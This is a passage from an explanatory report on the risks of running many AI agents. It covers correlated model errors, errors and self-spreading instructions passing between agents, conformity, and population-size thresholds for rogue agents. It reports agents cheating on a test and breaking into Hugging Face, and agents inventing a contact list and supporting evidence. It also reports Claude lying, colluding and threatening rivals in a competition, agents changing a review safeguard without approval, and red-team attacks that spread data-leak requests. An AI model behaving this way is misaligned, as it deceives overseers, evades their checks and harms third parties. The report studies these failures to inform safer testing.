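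*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also found no detectable preference among models for their own writing, but found that they share a preference for model-written text in general. If this holds, switching to another company's model would do little to correct that bias.

Voting has similar limits. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about two independent ones. By the formula used for this estimate, any number of similarly correlated judges would be worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel scored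 72.0% and its best member 71.8%.

A panel can even do worse than its best member. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. A company can't always tell in advance which model will be best, so a vote may still be better than picking a model at random.

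Votes help most when models that make mistakes give different wrong answers. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, compared ways of choosing among 12 attempted solutions to each of 30 competition maths problems. One model's most common answer was right for 37% of the problems, and the answer chosen by having a single model score the attempts was right for 30%. The answer that most models from different developers reached independently was right for 57%, the best possible result with those attempts. Maths problems have many possible wrong answers, so models that make mistakes seldom agree. But on a set of ten-option questions, every model in the panel gave the same wrong answer 14% of the time.

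Many safety decisions are a choice between approving and refusing, so voters who err all give the same wrong answer, rather than scattering across different ones as they do in maths. Voting is more promising for code, where faulty versions can fail on different inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote among three agent-written versions of a program cut average failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which mixing models gave less than half the gain expected if the models' errors were independent.

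If something in a shared codebase or website makes many agents misbehave at once, a monitor that runs on the same model and reads the same material might also react in the same way. Anderson therefore recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, which is already common, and ideally come from a different model family, which is less common.

### What diversity buys and what it costs

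The easiest way to make agents more diverse is to vary their instructions. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy, so the ten copies were worth about 2.1 independent agents, up from 1.6. Making the agents' answers more random had a similar effect but reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Mixing two models lowered the correlation slightly further, to 0.40.

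A company that pays for a second model should test whether it fails differently from the first. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated this for 38 models without looking at their errors. They used a file-compression program on pairs of models' answers to measure how much the answers had in common. Shared errors, after correcting for chance, were about half as common among the most different pairs as among the most similar ones. Differences in what the answers meant had almost no such effect. The compression measure predicted shared errors modestly, so it is better for narrowing down candidates than for certifying a pair as independent.

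Ordinary software can differ more from a language model than another language model does. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes 21 investment agents and warns that if they all share a model, their apparent variety could be "a single hidden bet". It suggests mixing in fixed calculations that don't use a language model. A fixed price cap, which the two Amazon booksellers lacked, doesn't depend on a model's judgement either, but such rules work only where someone can state the limit in advance.

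Diversity also replaces rare large failures with more frequent smaller ones. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of a fault that stops all its copies. A company that runs all its agents on one model loses them all about once every 2.7 years. If it divides them equally between two models with independent faults, it loses half of them about twice as often, but all of them only about once every 2,700 years. If the models share a tenth of their faults, it loses all its agents about once every 27 years, still a tenth as often as with one model.

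This is a good trade if the company can manage with half its agents. If a single failure can do the harm, such as leaking a customer database, adding a second model among the workers increases the risk, because either model's faults could cause the leak. Using the second model as a checker avoids this, since both the worker and the checker would have to fail. The company still has to pay for the checker, test it and maintain it separately, and a weaker checker may miss more errors overall even if it has fewer faults in common with the worker.

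### The case for one model

Running many agents on the same model makes faults easier to find and fix. If a company runs 10,000 agents on one model and each does 100 tasks a day, a flaw that appears once in a million tasks will appear about once a day, and a single fix will protect all the agents. If the company spread the agents evenly over ten models, each with its own such flaw, it would still see about one failure a day. But each flaw would appear only about once every ten days, and the company would need ten fixes.

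Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, make a similar argument about hiring. If every employer uses one algorithm, discrimination may be easier to detect and remove, because the outcomes follow directly from a single ranking. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem, and he and Hedden still accept that several equally good algorithms together hold more information than one. They suggest a compromise in which the different algorithms are combined into a single one that everybody uses, which can do at least as well as keeping them separate. They say it is unclear whether this is practical. For agents, it would mean running several models on every decision, which would cost more than running one.

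A fix applied to every copy of a model can also introduce a new fault in all of them. When Moltbook rewrote its single instruction file, posting halved across the site. A company with 10,000 agents can limit this risk by updating 100 first and watching them for a day, but the other 9,900 keep the old flaw in the meantime. That delay is reasonable for a change in how agents write reports, but not for a fix to a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

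## How do errors and bad behaviour spread between agents?

Agents that share a model can fail together without ever meeting. When agents do meet, one can also pass its mistake to another, even if they run on different models. The reproduction number, a term from the study of epidemics, measures this. For agents, it is the average number of further agents to which one affected agent passes an error or behaviour:

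R = contacts per hour × chance of passing it on at each contact × hours before correction

Suppose an agent wrongly believes that refunds no longer need a manager's approval. It deals with four other agents an hour, each has a 5% chance of adopting the belief, and somebody corrects the first agent after four hours. If the same applies to every agent that adopts the belief, each passes it to an average of R = 4 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.8 others. Because R is below 1, the belief dies out after reaching about 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first.

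If contacts double to eight an hour, R rises to 1.6. In the simplest epidemic model, any agent can meet any other and a corrected agent never relapses. If the belief takes hold, the share of agents that eventually adopt it, z, then satisfies:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

When R is 1.6, z is about 64%. The belief still has about a 36% chance of dying out early, because the first few agents may happen not to pass it on. But if it takes hold in a company with 10,000 agents, it reaches about 6,400 of them instead of five. Each agent is as easy to mislead as before, so a test of one agent would give the same result in both cases.

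The turning point is R = 1, which in this example means five contacts an hour. Adding agents doesn't raise R if each one keeps working with the same few others. But if each agent meets every other agent once every ten hours, each agent's contacts grow with the group, and R reaches 1 at 51 agents, the critical population size in this case.

### The contact list that never existed

Four AI Village agents spent days looking for an imaginary list of 93 contacts, which shows how hard it can be to correct an error. The agents were organising an event, and ran on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 made up a budget before it made up the list. When o3 asked Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

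An agent that had missed the whole conversation could still pick up the error from the file, because the file's name implied that somebody had exported 93 contacts. The agents' memories carried the error too. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that each Village agent updates its memory file after 40 actions and summarises the file when it gets too long. A note that o3 had mentioned a list could easily become a note that there was a list.

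When people corrected the agents, the file and the notes stayed in place. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that a language model summarised, reports that o3 gave digital fingerprints for files that weren't there. The organiser later corrected a second shared belief, that the event's sign-up form had lost responses. He thought one agent had made this up and the others had recorded it in their memories.

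In the formula, an agent counts as corrected only when it stops passing the error on, which may be long after somebody first points it out. Agents can also relapse when they reread an old file. If corrected agents can pick up an error again straight away, the outbreak in the simplest model no longer ends. With an R of 1.6, about 37.5% of agents would hold the error at any one time.

The case also shows a limit of mixing models. Agents from three companies all believed in the list, even though they might not all have invented the same one themselves. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky attributes the spread to agents' tendency to agree with each other and estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours to the list.

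Not everything spread this well. Gemini emailed all the other agents a picture for the event, and they ignored it. So how likely something is to spread depends on what it is, where agents keep it, and the agents themselves. Tekofsky also warns against generalising from the Village, which had only one copy of each model and no controlled comparison.

Newer models seem to do better. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes a later mix-up in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mistook a message about a comment on Claude Opus 4.5's blog for a task of its own. Sonnet searched its own four posts, found no such comment and reported the discrepancy 25 minutes after the original message.

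### How readily do agents pass things on?

It is hard to know in advance how likely an agent is to pass on an error or bad behaviour. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mind Viruses* for ideas and goals that lead an agent to spread them to others. A language model wrote the messages and kept improving the ones that spread best, so the results probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake would spread.

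In the first experiment, six coding agents shared a project, and one of them started with an idea to spread. After each agent had taken 30 turns, another model read the agents' memory files and counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly promoted the idea. Concern for whales spread widely. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Few agents became infected when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which had to pass the idea on to the rest.

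The second experiment tested longer chains. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then forgot everything except what was in their files. The newly infected agents then met uninfected ones. For messages containing a request for action, such as running an unknown script, the infection rate dropped slightly after the first meeting and then stayed roughly constant.

An agent infected the next one 55% of the time when the message was in the file of standing instructions that it loads at the start of every session. The rate was 17% when the message was in another file, mostly because the agent didn't try to spread it. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that a message can spread widely if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of infection at each meeting. By that rule, each infected agent would have to meet at least two others at 55% and six at 17%.

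Some ideas changed as they spread. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the agents' dependence on Linux computers over chains of up to ten meetings, but it kept spreading. A company that searched its agents' files only for the original wording would miss the later versions.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but currently limited and fairly easy to reduce. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost totally immune, even to messages developed to get past the warning. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the message. Agents with work to do were also less likely to spread messages, often because they got distracted. On a local copy of Moltbook, the same method failed to produce a message that spread well through posts alone. The researchers found attempts to spread such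 messages on the real Moltbook, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

These agents had little to remember besides the message, and most of the tests used two models. The warning may also help less against honest mistakes. For example, the Village's contact list contained no instruction to pass it on, so an agent looking out for manipulation would have had little reason to suspect it.

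### Agreement in larger groups

A group can also adopt a convention that none of its members favoured at first. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Two agents at a time each chose one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing them if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five games and didn't know it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by about the 15th round. Groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

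In a version with only the letters Q and M, agents on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which was indistinguishable from an even split. By the third game they chose it 56.3% of the time, because they reacted differently to the same mix of results depending on which letter had won. Groups then tended to settle on M, although testing new agents one at a time would have found no preference.

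Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always gave the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn an agreement. The 2% result came from groups of 48, where one such agent was enough.

Critics objected that the models might be repeating what they had learned about this game in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the researchers chose a well-established game deliberately, and that the groups also developed biases and tipping points. If training did play a part, the exact numbers are less likely to apply to other tasks. But a company's tests of single agents would still have missed the group's preference.

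Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, removed the points, so agents had no reward for agreeing. Agents on GPT-4o named the same thing "Dog" or "Cat" and learned only from each other's choices. In groups of 8, the winner varied from run to run. In groups of 800, it was consistently "Cat". Tanaka's model gives the chance that a slightly favoured name wins when each message contains one name:

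1 / (1 + e^(−Nh/α))

N is the number of agents, h is the strength of the bias and α is how far one message moves the listener, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose α is 0.5 and h is 0.01, so that an otherwise undecided agent says "Cat" 50.25% of the time. "Cat" then wins about 54% of the time with 8 agents, 73% with 50 and practically always with 800. A tester would need about 160,000 answers from single agents to have a fair chance of detecting that preference.

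The two studies differ on how quickly large groups agree. In Tanaka's study, the number of rounds needed to agree grew in proportion to group size, which would give people more time to notice a problem. Ashery and colleagues saw little slowdown in groups of up to 200, perhaps because their agents gained points by agreeing.

Both studies let any agent meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested other patterns of contact by using records of how four models choose to simulate groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Agents that could meet only four neighbours took up to 12 times as long to agree as agents that could meet anyone. But for most models, a stubborn minority could overturn a group's agreement more easily when contact was limited.

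The minority's position in the network mattered even more. In a network of 10,000 agents where a few had many more connections than the rest, overturning an agreement typically took about 3,500 stubborn agents if they were the least connected, about 1,600 if they were placed at random, and about 300 if they were the best connected. A company with limited time for checks should therefore start with the agents and files that the largest number of other agents rely on.

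Removing hostile agents from a group may come too late to undo their influence. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions and found that agents tended to follow what they saw as the majority. A few hostile agents could push a group past a tipping point, and the group kept its new position after those agents stopped.

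In these games, no letter or name is better than another. An agent that can run a program or open a file has some way to find out that the group is wrong, but the Village agents could do those things too.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were among the roughly 1,200 agents that had been using an unapproved message board, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that about 700 of that group joined the attack. Anderson describes an agent whose written reasoning cited its peers' conduct as a reason to continue.

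OpenAI had switched off monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* also acknowledges that the models ran with reduced safeguards. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how agents would behave with the usual protections.

It is also unclear whether contact changed the agents. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) argues that it did, because later agents accepted an earlier agent's mistaken account of how the test was scored. But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may mainly have connected agents that were already misbehaving. Both could be true, since contact can give a dishonest agent new beliefs and abilities without making an honest one dishonest. Vaid's experiments showed that seeing a cheat accepted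 can make agents cheat, but in a different setting. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 can't settle the question, because all 1,200 agents had used the board. Rerunning the test with the board hidden from some agents would help to settle it.

People corrected the agents' behaviour more slowly than it developed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using a message board but decided that the test didn't need to stop. An outside investigation covered 7 to 13 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Greenblatt reports that the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours.

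### What the safeguards cost

Halving any of the three quantities in the formula would lower an R of 1.6 to 0.8, but reducing contact also stops useful information from spreading. In a Village competition to play as many games as possible, agents told each other which games they were winning. Others copied those choices and scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the competition without shared messages, agents stuck with whatever game they had started.

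Limiting what other agents can change may work better than limiting which agents can talk. If an infected agent meets three others, Papadopoulos and colleagues' figures give an R (the average number of agents it infects) of 3 × 0.55 = 1.65 when the message gets into an agent's standing instructions, and 3 × 0.17 = 0.51 when it gets only into another file. Preventing agents from editing their standing instructions could therefore bring R below 1 and stop the spread without removing any contact, as long as attackers didn't adapt. But useful lessons would also have to go into a file that the agent is more likely to overlook, or wait for a person to approve them.

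Correcting errors faster requires checking claims before many agents rely on them. A simple program could have detected that the Village's mailing list contained no addresses. Once an error has spread, somebody has to remove it from files and memories. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that unless nearly all infected agents are reset at once, the remaining ones can reinfect the others. A full reset interrupts everyone's work and may delete useful notes along with the error.

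Another weakness of correction by people is that it slows down when they are busy. In the opening example, R was 0.8 with four contacts an hour and correction after four hours. If a backlog stretches the wait to six hours, R rises to 1.2, so an error that would normally die out can spread widely.

Recording where information came from also helps. If three agents mention a contact list, a fourth may treat this as three confirmations. A record of sources would show that all three got it from o3, and that o3 had no evidence. Once somebody finds the error, the record also shows which notes to delete. However, agents can lose the source when they summarise their memories, so software should attach it to the claim and keep it there. Tracing every small fact would waste agents' time, so a company could require a source only before actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as emailing 93 strangers.

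A warning in each agent's instructions is the least burdensome safeguard, since it takes one paragraph and doesn't reduce contact between agents. But it could make agents reject legitimate requests from colleagues. Anderson describes a similar tension in training, where agents need to resist bad ideas from a group without becoming so attached to their own goals that people can't correct them. A company could test for this by giving its agents a mix of false claims and useful corrections, with and without the warning, and counting how many of each they accept.

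## Can tests on a few agents show how many will behave?

A company that tests a safeguard on six agents still has to guess how six hundred would respond. Most tests before release rest on the same inference, that agents which are safe alone or in a small group will also be safe in a large one. Anderson found only two kinds of group test in developers' system cards: basic tests of what groups can do, in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents compete to make money.

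In that competition, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed this on Claude's training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. So a group test can find a fault that developers can fix. Showing that a larger group has no such fault is much harder. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but according to Crawley and Tanaka, its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

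### When safe members make an unsafe group

Suppose an agent has a rule to let others finish with a shared file before it saves its own changes. When it runs alone, it saves at once and passes every test, but two agents with this rule can wait for each other forever.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that willingness to accept correction can disappear in a similar way. In the paper's example, two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm. An agent can launch its campaign, scrap it, or wait for the marketing manager to decide. Both agents want the firm to make money, but each is optimistic about its own campaign and pessimistic about the other's. The manager knows what each campaign would earn but sometimes makes the wrong choice. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60.

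If the other agent scraps its campaign, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching, so it waits. With both campaigns still possible, they reason differently:

1. If the second agent waits, the first expects 0.41 from launching and 0.39 from waiting, so it launches.
2. The second agent now expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, because the manager might run only the first campaign, which it expects to lose money. It launches too.
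3. The first agent still prefers launching, at −0.10, to waiting, at −0.18.

Both agents therefore launch without asking, although each would have expected about 0.4 if both had waited.

When alone, these agents accepted correction by a margin of only 0.01. A test that measured the margin would have given some warning, but a pass-or-fail test would not. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining the two payoffs. If the payoffs simply add up, this failure can't happen with any number of agents. Separate budgets would therefore help here, as long as the campaigns didn't affect each other's sales. The result is a proof about idealised agents that decide at the same moment and can't communicate, so it doesn't show how often language models would fail this way.

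In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues gave an example in which the outcome depends on what the agents expect each other to do. Two countries' agents each detect a cyber threat. If both wait for people to decide, each gets 6 points, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent therefore does best by doing what the other does. The agents would pass a test in which both happened to wait, but a false report that one was about to act could make both act.

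Groups of real agents can also fail at a task that a single agent does well. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models were right 17% to 36% of the time.

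### A size limit in random systems

Some systems change suddenly at a certain size. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May asked when a community of many species would recover from a small disturbance, assuming that each species would recover if it were alone. If the links between species are random and the community is large, it almost certainly recovers when

s√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly doesn't when the left side is above 1. S is the number of members, C is the share of pairs that are linked, and s is the typical strength of a link, compared with how strongly each member returns to normal by itself. If s and C are both 0.1, the limit is 1,000 members. With 900 members the left side is 0.95 and disturbances die out. With 1,100 it is 1.05 and they grow, even though the members and links are no different in kind.

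For agents, a disturbance might be one agent renting too many servers, and a link might make another agent rent more or fewer in response. S × C is roughly the number of others that each agent is linked to, so at the limit each agent is linked to about 100 others. If each agent kept the same number of links as the group grew, S × C wouldn't change, and the group could grow to any size without crossing the limit.

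May also assumed that links push up as often as down, so many of the effects cancel out. But copies of one model might all react in the same direction. If every link in the example pushed the same way, the effects would add up and the limit would fall from 1,000 agents to about 100. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* found that links between predators and prey make a system more stable, while links in which both sides benefit or both compete make it less stable. Some predator–prey networks can be stable at any size.

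Real systems aren't random, and May's prediction failed on real food webs. Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues (2016) tested it on 116 webs from around the world in *No complexity–stability relationship in empirical ecosystems*. Stability was unrelated to the number of species, the share of species pairs that were linked or the strength of the links. Most links were weak, and each predator's effect on its prey was tied to the prey's effect on the predator. When the researchers replaced the real mix of strong and weak links with strengths drawn from a bell curve, the more complex webs were less stable, as May had predicted.

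The two papers' findings on weak links conflict. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* found that a great many of them make predator–prey networks less likely to be stable. The size of the systems may explain the difference, because the food webs had only 6 to 54 species, and Jacquet and colleagues think May's mathematics may fit much larger systems better.

Their objection is weaker for agents than for food webs. Species join a food web one after another, and combinations that can't last tend to disappear before anyone studies them. A company can start a thousand agents in an afternoon, with links that nobody has tried. But the company can't use May's formula to work out how many agents it can safely run unless it has a measurement of s for them.

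### A population that grows only when it is large

A larger population can also be more dangerous because it is more capable. Crawley and Tanaka's model of rogue agents works in rounds:

1. All N agents work together on one attempt to take over more computers.
2. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), which rises with N.
3. If it succeeds, the population gains an average of κ new agents for each existing one.
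4. In every round, the population also loses a share μ of its agents, for example because people shut them down.

On average, the population grows if κ × p(N) is greater than μ. Gains equal losses when the success rate is p_crit = μ/κ. If each success adds one agent for every two that exist (κ = 0.5), and the population loses 10% of its agents each round (μ = 0.1), p_crit is 0.1/0.5, or 20%.

The population size at which the success rate reaches that level is:

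N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

N_ref is the number of agents tested, p_ref is their success rate, and β is the collaboration gain, or how quickly failure becomes rarer as the population grows. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and β is 0.035, so each doubling of the population makes failure only 2.4% less likely. With the gains and losses above, a population of 16 would shrink by an average of 5% a round and soon die out. But N_crit is about 463, so a population of 500 of the same agents would grow.

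Small changes to the example change this threshold a lot. Crawley and Tanaka calculated the last three variants in the table, and the others follow from the formula.

| Version of the example | Sizes at which the population grows |
|---|---|
| Original | Above 463 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.07 instead of 0.035 | Above 86 |
| 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | Above about 90 |
| People shut agents down a quarter faster | Above about 2,900 |
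| Useful work grows more slowly than the population | Above 1,714 |
| A shared bottleneck limits useful work | Above 550 |
| Agents increasingly get in each other's way | Between 761 and 2,610 |

The collaboration gain would be hard to measure accurately enough. With 32 agents, a gain of 0.035 means a success rate of 12.2%, and a gain of 0.07 means 14.3%. Even a tester who knew the success rate for 16 agents exactly would need around 2,000 runs to tell the two rates apart reliably.

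Crawley and Tanaka also fitted their curve to OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test in which agents had to write working attacks on software. The gain ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. In the original example, a gain of 0.025 would put the threshold at about 1,780 agents, and a gain of 0.069 would put it at about 88. Crawley and Tanaka warn against extrapolating from three group sizes. The test also didn't measure whether agents could add to their own population.

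The model also depends on several assumptions:

- Agents share their discoveries and mostly avoid repeating each other's work.
- The mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as the population grows.
- A success brings in new agents in proportion to the number already there.
- Computers to take over don't run out.
- Large populations lose the same share of their agents as small ones.

The last assumption may be the least realistic, because a thousand rogue agents should be easier to notice than ten. If losses rose quickly enough with size, there might be no threshold. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that current agents are near a threshold. Their model is a reason to test larger populations, but it can't show which sizes are safe.

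### What happened when researchers added agents

Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 coding agents build a fantasy game together for 12 hours and measured the share of proposed changes that the agents merged into the main version. This share fell steeply as groups of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents grew, so a test with 10 of them would have overestimated the share that 80 would merge. At 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they left most of them unfinished, often because the changes conflicted.

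Newer models merged most of their changes even in large groups, though the games were poor in every case. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so largely by working on separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while working on shared files. So the effect of group size differed between models, and a high merge rate could mean either that agents cooperated well or that they hardly interacted.

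Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agensh*, tested more agents, up to 1,024, on the same model. The agents had six hours to rebuild existing software without seeing its code or using the internet, and chose their own tasks without a manager. On five hard programs, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 20.7% with 8, 26.5% with 32 and 28.8% with 128. On one of the five, the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

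The agents also organised themselves differently as their numbers grew, although they had the same instructions. Groups of 8 agreed on how their parts of a program would fit together. In groups of 128, agents chose reviewers for their experience and set up a standard procedure for checking and merging code. After some failures, they changed the procedure so that the reviewer could update, test, check and merge the author's work alone. In groups of 1,024, several agents specialised in merging, and others sent requests to more than one of them and used whichever responded first.

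Changing who checks what may have been sensible, but it altered a safeguard without anyone's approval. Zhan and colleagues report this change only for the group of 128, though smaller groups might make it too. Larger groups have more interactions, so rare behaviour is more likely to appear in them at least once. The larger groups also used more computing power, since every agent had the same six hours, so their higher scores may not come from cooperation alone.

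Agreement can get harder in larger groups. In Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer's *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), agents had to agree on a number but had no reason to prefer any particular one. They often failed even without saboteurs, and larger groups failed more, mostly by stalling or running out of time. Classical theory guarantees that some procedure can produce agreement despite B saboteurs if there are at least 3B + 1 agents in total, so ten agents could cope with three saboteurs. But *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that language models can fail well within that range. The guarantee covers agents that follow the procedure exactly, which ordinary software does more reliably than a language model.

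*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reported that a group becomes very unlikely to agree above a critical size, which depends on how strongly agents follow the majority. When 60% of a group holds an opinion, the majority grows if 69% of agents adopt that opinion after seeing this, and shrinks if only 55% do. For Llama 3 70B, the tendency to follow the majority became too weak for agreement at around 50 agents. More capable models still agreed in the largest groups tested, which puts their critical sizes at about 1,000 or higher.

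*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces this limit to perception. An agent that could judge proportions equally well in a list of any length would have no critical size. The limit may arise because agents in larger groups have to read longer lists of opinions. If so, a program that counted the opinions for them might remove the limit.

### Microsoft's network of a hundred agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where over 100 agents had been posting, trading and sending messages for weeks. In one test, the researchers asked an agent to reveal private data and forward the request to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, using more than 100 model calls. In another test, a false accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents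 invented evidence to support it.

Single-agent tests would have missed both problems. But Microsoft Research didn't vary the size of the network, so the results don't show that either problem required a hundred agents. The forwarded message needed only six agents, few enough for an ordinary laboratory test. The false accusation is better evidence for testing a large, established network, because it spread through agents that already had reputations and a public forum.

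Microsoft contrasts these results with an earlier test in a simulated market, where advanced models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly immune to planted instructions. In the network, even models such as GPT-5 struggled. But the models, tasks and attacks all differed, so something other than the number of agents could explain the difference. A few agents in the network also took up security habits that limited how far attacks spread.

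### When larger groups do better

More agents don't always make a group less safe. *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023) found that adding agents can reduce the effect of hallucinations (things a model makes up) and may make group decisions steadier. Each agent in that study held a number and mostly moved it towards the average. If each number has an independent error of about 10, the average of 100 such numbers has an error of about 1.

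Voting can have the same benefit. If each agent is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of 101 agents is right about 98% of the time. But if each agent is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. In a test with three agents, the majority would be right 43% of the time, close to a single agent's 45%. Larger groups magnify their members' tendencies, good or bad, and errors that agents share don't average out.

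Larger groups may also be better at finding faults. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws while sharing tips on a forum. Agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, compared with 21 when they searched assigned areas separately. The group used about four times as much text and could search more widely. Within the assigned areas, the two methods seemed to find a similar number of flaws per unit of text. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so a company that uses agents for defence would want both methods. A developer that tested only separate agents would have missed most of the flaws the group could find for an attacker.

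### Raising the number in stages

Crawley and Tanaka recommend population pacing, which means gradually raising the number of agents in a controlled environment while measuring how their abilities change. The developer then estimates the critical size, keeps deployments below it, and repeats the process for each new model.

Increasing the number of agents in small steps helps even if the estimate is wrong. In the original example, with the gains and losses used above, a population of 512 agents would be just over the threshold and grow by about 0.1% a round, while a population of 10,000 would grow by about 4%. Somebody who reached 512 by doubling from 256 would have much longer to notice the growth and stop it than somebody who went straight to 10,000.

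A group may also slow down before it reaches a limit, which would give testers a warning. In May's model with s = C = 0.1, a disturbance can take about 13 times as long to fade with 900 members as with 100. In the coordination experiments, the time to reach agreement rose rapidly as groups of Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o agents approached their critical sizes. Testers should therefore record how long a group takes to agree or recover, since a group that still succeeds may be close to failing.

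Testers can also check whether incidents per agent rise as they add agents. Suppose ten agents cause one incident a week. If twenty agents cause two, they are probably failing separately, and a thousand would cause about 100 a week. If twenty cause about four, incidents may be rising with the number of pairs, and a thousand could cause about 11,000. With so few incidents, testers would need many weeks of data to be sure which pattern they were seeing.

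The main drawback is cost. Doubling from 16 agents to more than 10,000 takes ten steps, and the last one needs 16,384 agents, slightly more than all the earlier stages combined. A company that can afford to test only 100 could run 1,000 as ten separate groups of 100. That works only if the groups stay separate, because a shared server or file would join them into a larger, untested group.

### Simulating the rest

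Simulations cost less and can't do damage outside the test. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put agents in 15 controlled scenarios and repeated each one, changing only how the agents interacted. Harmful patterns such as price collusion and following a mistaken majority appeared often, and warnings in the agents' instructions often failed to prevent them.

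Their agents also did worst on moderately unclear tasks and better on very clear or very unclear ones. A tester who tried only the two extremes would have missed the worst results. Group size could have a similar effect. In one version of Crawley and Tanaka's model, only middle-sized populations grow, so tests with 10 and 10,000 agents can't establish how 1,000 will behave.

Simulating thousands of agents that each run a language model still takes a lot of computing power. Replacing each agent with a simple rule based on the model's recorded choices takes less, and Passaro and colleagues did this for their largest groups.

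But the rule has to stay accurate as the group grows. Llama 3 70B followed majorities less strongly when it had more opinions to read, so a simulation based on its responses in groups of ten would wrongly predict agreement in groups of a thousand. Researchers can reduce this risk by measuring responses at several group sizes and checking the simulation against at least one large group of real agents.

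## Who can limit the total when no one runs all the agents?

A developer can learn how many of its own agents it can safely run by raising the number in stages. This method can't protect a website used by agents from a hundred companies, because each company knows only how many agents it runs itself.

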